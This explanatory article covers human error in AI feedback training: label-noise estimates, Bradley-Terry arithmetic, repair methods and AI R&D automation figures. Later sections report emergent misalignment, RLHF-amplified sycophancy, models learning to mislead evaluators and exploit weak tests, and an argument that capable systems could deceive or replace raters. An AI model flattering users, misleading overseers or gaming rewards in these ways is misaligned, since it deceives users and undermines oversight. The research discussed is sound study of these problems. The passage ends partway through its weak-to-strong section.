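# Human error in AI training: should automated systems keep learning from human mistakes and corrections?

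## What it means to learn from human mistakes, and the two arguments about it

In AI training, *human feedback* is any human judgement that developers use to shape a model, whether a demonstration of good work, a label, a rating, a choice between two answers, or a correction. Much of the usefulness of chatbots and coding assistants comes from it. But the people who give feedback get tired, misread things, share popular misconceptions and reward answers that sound confident, so a model that learns from their judgements can pick up their errors along with their knowledge. Developers now hand a growing part of this work to automatic checks and other AI models. This change may remove human error from training or make some of it permanent.

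### How developers train a language model, and where people come in

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. In *pretraining*, developers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Pretraining alone gives models sophisticated abilities, as the UK government noted in an early discussion paper on frontier AI. People contribute mostly without knowing it, by having written the text. Engineers also choose which sources to include and what to filter out.

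Some of that text is about the seasons. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes them, but many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun, and some have written so. (The Earth is nearest in early January, during the northern winter.) A model pretrained on both explanations can produce either.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. People write many of these examples or edit drafts of them, so whoever writes the example about the seasons decides which explanation the model is trained on.

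The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. For example, a rater picks Answer A, which flatly states that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, over Answer B, which explains the tilt correctly but with some hedging.

No rater could judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use a stock of such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which outputs judges prefer and gives each a score. A standard formula ties scores to choices. If r_A and r_B are the two scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is

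1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If seven in ten raters choose A, the wrong answer, then A's best-fitting score is higher than the other answer's by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This technique, reinforcement learning, is much older than chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces it from early work on dynamic programming to its present use on language models. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In the idealised mathematics, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty.

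With β = 1, a model that starts out giving A and B equally often ends at odds of 7 to 3, which is the raters' own split. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, it ends at about 69 to 1, so it is wrong more than 98 times in 100 when only seven raters in ten were wrong. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the usual one. If seven raters in ten had chosen the correct answer, the tilt, the same training would have produced a model far more reliable than the raters.

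People also do work that the word "feedback" doesn't usually bring to mind. They write the questions the model practises on, the guidelines raters follow, and the tests and answer keys used to score its work. They also set β. After training, they probe the model for faults and decide whether to release it. Once it is released, users correct it or press a thumbs-down button, and developers may use some of those signals in the next round of training.

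### Errors, substitutes and checks

If the rater's finger slipped, the choice of A was a *random error*. Such errors have no consistent direction, so they cancel out over many judgements. If otherwise well-informed raters slip one time in ten, the answer about tilt still scores much higher. If the rater believes the story about distance, or habitually takes confidence for knowledge, the mistake is a *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction. More comparisons from similar raters would not remove it and would only make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise.

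A *correction* gives more information than a choice between answers because it marks a particular output or step as wrong and shows or implies a better one. For example, a reviewer might replace "closer to the sun" with "tilted towards the sun".

Developers can replace the human rater in two main ways. One is *AI feedback*, in which a model judges instead of a person. The other is a *verifiable reward*, a score that a program computes from a check such as a unit test (a short program that tests whether code behaves as it should), a proof checker or a known answer. In *self-training*, a model trains on its own outputs or judgements. If each round's data and scores come only from the system, the process is a *closed loop*. If the judge model in a closed loop shares the misconception about the seasons, each round will select more essays that say summer is hot because the sun is nearer. The error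 then persists because the process that should correct it now reproduces it, which is called *lock-in*.

An *independent check* could break the loop. This is evidence about correctness whose errors the system neither produces nor shares, such as an astronomical table with the date of the Earth's closest approach to the Sun. A person may or may not provide such a check. For example, a rater who learned about the seasons from the chatbot can't independently check its answers about them, however carefully the rater works.

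A person *in the loop* approves each decision, while a person *on the loop* monitors an automatic process and can intervene. Both are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. For example, a reviewer who half remembers the tilt might approve answer A because an AI judge gave it nine out of ten. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help weaker judges, including people, evaluate the work of stronger systems. A modest example would be an assistant that splits answer A into separate claims and suggests looking up the date of closest approach.

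### Three meanings of one phrase

"Learning from human mistakes" can mean imitating them. A model is trained on data that contains a wrong explanation, or with a reward model that favours one, and reproduces it. Nobody has marked the explanation as a mistake, so nothing in the training distinguishes it from a correct one.

Learning from human mistakes can also mean training on corrections. Someone marks the mistake and supplies a better answer, and the model trains on the pair. The mistake can then teach the model what to avoid, or how to recognise and repair similar errors. A developer who deleted every misconception from the data would delete these examples too.

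People can also learn by finding and correcting errors in the system, which makes them better judges. The rater who picked answer A sees a colleague's objection, looks up the January date, and judges the next fifty answers on astronomy better. The company may also rewrite its guidelines. If the company replaces the rater, today's model may be no worse, but fewer people will be able to judge later models.

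These processes call for different evidence. Studies of whether models copy misconceptions from the web show little about whether models learn from marked corrections, and neither kind of study can establish what happens to human judgement when people stop using it. A proposal to replace raters with an answer key involves all three processes, which is one reason people who argue about such proposals can misunderstand each other.

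### How far AI development runs without people in late 2026

The most recent official description of how AI is used in AI research is the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a United Kingdom government body. According to the primer, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this delegation AI R&D automation, and calls the full version, in which no human intervenes, recursive self-improvement. Some companies use the second term more loosely, for any feedback from AI on improving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

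In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) described a similar situation in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND. Several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements in models, only scattered figures that the companies chose to release.

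Anthropic's figures are the most striking, and the company reported them itself. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to an Anthropic essay summarised in the newsletter kenhuangus. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which the Los Angeles Times explains as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Inc. Russia (2026), citing a letter from AISI's leadership to the British prime minister, reported that the share that Claude leads was below 1% in February and that AI has a substantial part in more than 90% of the research work.

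OpenAI's numbers are self-reported too. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) puts the success rate of agents working alone at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) noted that work that looks finished can also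 contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

Outside researchers have measured the pace of AI development, but they depend on the companies' co-operation. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work and estimated that since October 2025 its models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which serves mainly as a research assistant to people who remain in control. The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of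 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In one small test that did not rely on a laboratory's own reporting, researchers from Princeton, Stanford, AISI and other institutions gave agents six days, a $3,000 budget and the central question of an unpublished conference paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that in the two cases, the agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers unaided, but the human graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' automatic reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly failed to act on them and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Two papers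 are a very small sample, and the graders may have been severe because they knew their own solution to the question. Still, the agents had more trouble changing course in response to faults than finding them.

These figures measure code, tasks or speed, not the share of training ratings, labels and rewards that comes from people. They show how fast people are leaving the surrounding work, but only hint at how much human feedback remains. The two are connected because AI output has to be checked. In its letter, as Inc. Russia reports it, AISI warns that if agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to give the review to other AI systems, and errors that slip through can shape the next generation of models. AISI also concedes that nobody knows when development will speed up or by how much.

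### The case for removal and the case for preservation

The *case for removal* has three premises.

1. Human feedback contains errors.
2. Training passes these errors on to the model, or makes them worse.
3. The available substitutes err less, or less harmfully.

If all three premises hold, developers should take people out of the training loop wherever a substitute exists. Hardly anyone denies that feedback contains errors, but the number and kind of errors matter a great deal. The premise about training is true of the seven raters who chose answer A but not of the rater whose finger slipped, because training on many judgements can average out random errors. The argument depends mostly on the comparison with substitutes, which requires showing that something else is better than the raters, not just that raters are bad at astronomy. An answer key is plainly better for the question about the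 seasons, but no key exists for whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, and a judge model has its own biases. A substitute that errs more often than a rater may still err "less harmfully" if its errors are scattered and visible, while the rater's rare errors all go in the same direction.

The *case for preservation* has four.

1. Automated training still contains errors, human ones among them.
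2. A loop without an independent check keeps some of these errors, or multiplies them.
3. People supply independent checks that the substitutes cannot.
4. People do catch errors in practice.

People wrote the answer key, the unit test and the text that the judge model trained on, so human mistakes can enter a training process even when it has no human raters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, gives some support to the premise about loops. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes to themselves, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. It lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints.

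That argument supports independent checks, but not necessarily human ones. An astronomical table is independent of the chatbot and can be used to check its answers without a human rater. The case for preservation also needs evidence that human judgement can catch errors that tables, tests and other models miss, and that people do catch them on an ordinary working day, with a queue of answers to review and a machine's score beside each one. Otherwise, keeping people in the loop costs money and gives false reassurance.

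Both arguments can be partly right, because they may concern different errors. Replacing human raters looks best where they make mistakes that the substitute does not, such as slips, errors from fatigue, or favoring confident prose on questions with a checkable answer. Keeping them looks best where a careful reader would catch errors that the substitute misses. For example, an answer key that accepts any answer containing the word "tilt" will pass one that says the Earth warms up because it tilts closer to the sun. A company could sensibly use the key to score the answers and pay somebody to read a sample of them. Neither policy helps with an error that everyone shares. If the rater, the judge model and whoever wrote the answer key all learned that the Earth is nearer to the sun in summer, the mistake will remain until somebody looks up when the Earth is closest to the sun.

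## How often human feedback is wrong, and in what ways

Nobody has counted the errors in human feedback directly, because a count requires the right answers, and developers mostly ask people for judgements when they don't have those answers. Researchers instead estimate error rates, and their estimates for public datasets range from under 2% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from researchers defining errors differently.

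### Estimates of the error rate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compared five public datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models, using Cleanlab, a program that searches for labels that may be wrong. Such programs train a classifier on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag an item when the classifier confidently predicts a label different from the recorded one.

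| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flagged label may still be correct. A classifier that has learned little about what makes an answer good will flag correct labels, and it will miss a mistake so common that it has learned to predict it. If labels were assigned by coin toss, any classifier's predictions would disagree with about half of them. The SHP figure could therefore mean that the dataset's labels are almost worthless, or just that the classifier could hardly predict them.

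The kind of label may explain part of the gap between HelpSteer and the two datasets at the bottom. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF records which of two answers a person chose, and SHP infers that preference from Reddit votes. In a comparison, a good answer can be rejected or a poor one preferred, depending on the other answer. Pan and colleagues model answers one at a time, so these labels can look like mistakes even when the comparisons were correct.

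Other summaries give figures in between. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that put noise above 20% in many preference datasets. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation.

Researchers can also compare human labels with a more trusted reference. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two simulated robot-hand tasks in which a program computes the true reward. Human choices contradicted the program 60% of the time in one task and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random mistakes alone should not push the rate past 50%. Unless the samples were small, people were probably responding to something the reward doesn't measure, such as how smooth a movement looked.

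Who counts as wrong depends on whose judgment is used as the reference. In a test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations that an AI judge had also scored for correctness. They rated 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good and agreed with the AI judge on 41 of the other 57, or 72%. The paper uses the annotators as the reference and concludes that the judge tracks human opinion reasonably well. A researcher who trusted the judge more could count the 16 disagreements as human errors and report an error rate of 28%. Some of the 16 may not be errors at all, since two people can legitimately prefer different answers. Liu and colleagues therefore say that a company can't conclude that a label is mistaken just because another rater would have chosen differently.

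### The causes, and whether there is a fact to be wrong about

Slips are the clearest kind of error, because a tired rater who clicks on the wrong answer has made a mistake by their own standards, even on a question of taste. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who attends to some share of the items and labels the rest at random. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so in this model a rater who mislabels 20% of the items is labeling 40% of them at random.

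Fatigue may also bias ratings in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful work could shift what raters reward, for example towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If rested raters split evenly between answers A and B, strained raters favour A by 70 to 30, and each group provides half of the labels, then 60% of the labels will favour A, however many the company buys. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal this bias, because people who work under the same conditions may shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't measured this hypothesised effect, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

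There is better evidence that people's mistakes lean toward the answer that takes less effort. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels. When they had to supply a correction for each label they marked as wrong, they corrected fewer labels and accepted more wrong ones.

Missing expertise is different because the rater can't fix it by trying harder. The question often has a factual answer, such as whether a contract clause protects the client, but the rater doesn't know it. Experts also err. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare them. Individual comparisons matched the intended order about 67% of the time. When the attorneys instead scored documents against a checklist, the match rate was 54%, barely better than chance.

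Yet the attorneys did very well as a group. Rankings built from about 50 comparisons for each of the 30 tasks had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. Combining the comparisons would not have helped so much unless the individual errors mostly cancelled out. The intended order may not always be right, since a prompt for a weaker document could sometimes produce a decent one.

Raters also reward length, polish and confidence. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), a study of people judging explanations of ableist language, reports that human and AI annotations were about equally accurate, but 44% of participants preferred the AI's and 23% the human's. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure. Preferring the better-presented answer is reasonable if the content is equally good, but it causes errors when that answer is wrong.

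Flattery can also skew feedback. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out mathematically when this preference carries over into a reward model, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out such errors because, as Yang and colleagues warn, raters may agree only because they all rely on the same surface cues.

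Other disagreements come from values. If one rater finds a joke about religion harmless and another finds it cruel, there may be no fact that makes either of them wrong. A dataset can still misrepresent how many people hold each view if its raters all come from one country or age group. Raters can also appear to disagree about values when they have only interpreted the instructions differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and comforting to another, and clearer instructions would resolve that.

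### Answers with no stable preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People can also form *constructed preferences*, which they assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These contain some information, but rewording the question can change the answer.

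To look for these in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, 36% were. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, well above the overall 20%, probably because many annotators had only a few such pairs.

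One person rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, though a rater has almost nothing to judge in a greeting. Another person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version of it. At least one of those two scores must be wrong, because the requests are essentially the same.

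Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores to identical content. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process and one as a real but unsettled opinion. Because they had selected these ratings for inconsistency, the proportions don't show that more than half of all feedback consists of non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about.

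In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If the inconsistency were only random, removing those annotators would have left the averages roughly unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias towards permissiveness among unstable raters, but they leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The scale may account for some of the difference, since a person who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

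A defender of ordinary practice can reply that someone who picks A in three out of four contexts still has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The objection is strongest for judgements that lack an answer key, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. In those cases, averaging can't recover a true value from some of what developers call noise, because there isn't one.

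### What more data can fix

The first section used a formula to turn the gap between two scores into a probability of choosing A. This formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the difference between random and systematic error easy to calculate.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B, and that slips flip 20% of the labels at random. A label favours A if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

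0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20, to 0.75, but A stays ahead. The slips mainly mean that the company has to pay for more comparisons. They multiply A's margin over an even split by 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. The number of comparisons needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse of its square, so the smaller margin alone requires 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times as many. Labels that split 68 to 32 also vary more than labels that split 80 to 20, which raises the total to about 3.8 times as many. A's lead reaches twice its standard error after roughly 7 clean comparisons or 27 noisy ones.

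If 60% of raters sincerely prefer the wrong answer on a class of questions, the wrong answer's score will be higher than the right answer's by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 0 to 0.8, so there is still some doubt about which answer the raters prefer. With 10,000 comparisons, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The extra data makes the estimate of the raters' preference more precise but does not correct their error. The next section covers what a language model does with such a reward model.

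### How repair methods work, and what they miss

A developer who knows the rate of random flips can undo their effect on average. In the example with slips, subtracting 0.2 from 0.68 and dividing by 0.6 gives the original 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Robust DPO, a method that builds the same correction into the training objective. The divisor approaches zero as the flip rate approaches 50%, the point at which the labels carry no information.

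Real raters differ in how often they err, so other methods estimate each rater's reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference. Its algorithm estimates these preferences from the votes, measures how often each rater matches the estimates, and then estimates the preferences again with more weight on raters who matched more often. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

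The gains were uneven. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the method raised a small Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. With a different training method, the same Qwen model gained seven points on another benchmark. Much of the repair consisted of dropping uncertain comparisons. The share that the algorithm treated as ties and left out of training rose from 12% to 29%. AI judges score both benchmarks, so the gains show that those judges, not necessarily people, preferred the models' answers more often.

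Pan and colleagues look for bad labels instead of bad raters. Their method compares each label with the labels of answers that have similar meanings and leaves out the ones that fit worst. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, the reward model's mean squared error was 0.063 with this method, compared with 0.083 under ordinary training. But the test used planted errors, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and that noise that imitates a systematic pattern could defeat it.

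A company can also try to prevent errors by monitoring raters. An expert could recheck some of their work, but Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four datasets it would take 100 to 500 rechecked labels to tell a careful rater from a careless one, because so many comparisons are close calls. A company that could afford this every week could hire the experts to do the labelling, but their work would need checking too. Liu and colleagues instead propose showing raters some items twice. A rater with perfectly steady preferences who attends to every item will agree with themselves every time, while one who attends to 60% of items will agree about 80% of the time.

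Companies could then pay for consistency. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, as checks accumulate, pay that rises steadily with the measured score gets closer to the ideal than a single bonus for passing a threshold. But in the *Bias in the Loop* experiment with real annotators, extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the AI's suggestions. The experiment used a different task and pay scheme, so it doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that companies can't rely on pay to make annotators careful.

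These methods all treat agreement as evidence of correctness, whether with other raters, with similar items or with the rater's own earlier answer. They can find random errors because those reduce agreement, but they can miss a shared misconception because it produces agreement. A rater who firmly believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun will pass the repeated-item test. If most of the other raters believe it too, a reliability algorithm may rate the few who know that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons as less reliable.

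Correcting for slips can make feedback less accurate. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer and slips flip 20% of labels at random, 56% of the labels will favour the wrong answer. The standard correction raises that share back to 60%.

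## When models copy human errors, exploit them or average them out

A mistake in the training data can have three effects. The model may *copy* it, for example by repeating a wrong explanation of the seasons. Training may *exploit* it. If raters tend to overlook some flaw, training for their approval can produce more and more answers with that flaw. Or training may *average out* the mistake, leaving the model more accurate than the people who taught it. Researchers have found all three effects, though people who argue for removal assume that the first two are the usual results.

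### Copying, and how narrow training can spread

Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes a model more likely to reproduce every word in them, correct or not, so a model fine-tuned on insecure code learns to write insecure code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model also began giving malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

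In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of wrong answers produced this kind of behaviour, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

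Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data causes misalignment by mixing correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the set. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, the researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. This feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, even though the model still passed the behavioural test. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

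This suggests that pretraining on novels, quotations and arguments teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A character who enjoys giving harmful advice would make the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. Later work supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds the relevant internal directions before any misaligned model exists, so they are less likely to be a by-product of the fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for their origins, repeatedly finding stories about villains and domination.

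The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps (120 examples by their count, though a summary in the same paper gives 200), and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. This removed most of the broad misbehaviour but not all of the copied mistake, since the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

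All of these wrong answers came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software and about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded the incoherent models, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1% for every dataset. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and neither had much effect on the toxic persona feature.

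This result is important to the case for removal because it concerns the kind of error that raters and demonstrators actually make. Honest mistakes may be less harmful because they don't suggest a malicious author. The reason is probably not that they are harder to spot, since subtle errors did the most damage in the synthetic data. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially data that is more clearly malicious. But their results give little reason to think that a careless annotator will make a model malicious, and the model is more likely to make the same mistakes as the annotator.

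### Exploiting, and the argument that approval is a flawed target

Models that copy human data tend to reproduce its errors about as often as they occur there. Reinforcement learning can make these errors much more common, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the most general argument for expecting this in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

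He starts from the claim that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If so, a learner that predicts ratings as accurately as possible must predict the errors too, because knowing only which answers are good would lead it to mispredict the mistaken ratings. The learned scores will be too high wherever people are too generous, and maximising the scores will favour those cases. A sufficiently capable system could also get high scores by deceiving the raters or replacing them.

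On this view, a better reward model doesn't help, because it learns the raters' errors more accurately. Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts, where failed predictions correct a system's wrong beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits every training example but goes wrong elsewhere.

The claim about regular errors is well supported for length, polish and flattery, but not for slips. The claim that a learner must absorb them is less secure, because with limited data the truth may be easier to learn than the raters' mistakes. The arithmetic in the first section shows that maximising flawed scores magnifies the flaw, since it turned a preference held by seven raters in ten into odds of 69 to 1. The experiments below can't confirm or refute the last step, from flattering the raters to replacing them, because it concerns systems far more capable than those tested.

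*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the starting model's answers. This means training initially makes the model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that don't, and less sycophantic if they score lower.

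Suppose that a model endorses users' false beliefs 20% of the time and that endorsing answers all score 0.5 higher than the others. This gap corresponds to just 62 raters in 100 preferring the flattering answer. With the penalty from the first section at β = 1, training raises the rate of endorsement from 20% to 29%. At β = 0.2, it reaches 75%. (These figures are invented, but in April 2025 OpenAI did withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.)

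In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether training for approval makes errors harder to detect. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

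The key measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
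| Programs, score from the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented more plausible evidence, contradicted themselves less and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

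Other researchers soon built on these results. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, cites the 9.4-point gain in approval, alongside a 1.8-point drop in correctness, as a real-world demonstration of its theory. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no support for the original claims there. In a December 2025 post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they acknowledged that this counter-evidence "is not comprehensive".

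The false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result illustrates how a model can learn to exploit a crude substitute for a human judge. Even without bugs, it wouldn't show what happens when people rate code, because the reward came from two automatic tests that Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how people check programs.

Other evidence also shows that answers can become less honest while winning more approval. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language produced without regard for truth, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language measured in the study became more common on a test about products for sale. On political questions the increases were smaller, at about 10% for weasel words and 4% for *paltering*, which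 means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results do not show that people became worse at spotting false answers, which is what Wen and colleagues tried to show.

### Averaging out, and students that surpass their teachers

A model can also learn from faulty labels and become more accurate than whoever supplied them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for a fallible human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

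In an image recognition experiment, AlexNet, an old vision model, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The measure of success was how much of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9% the stronger model recovered when it learned from AlexNet's labels, which was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%.

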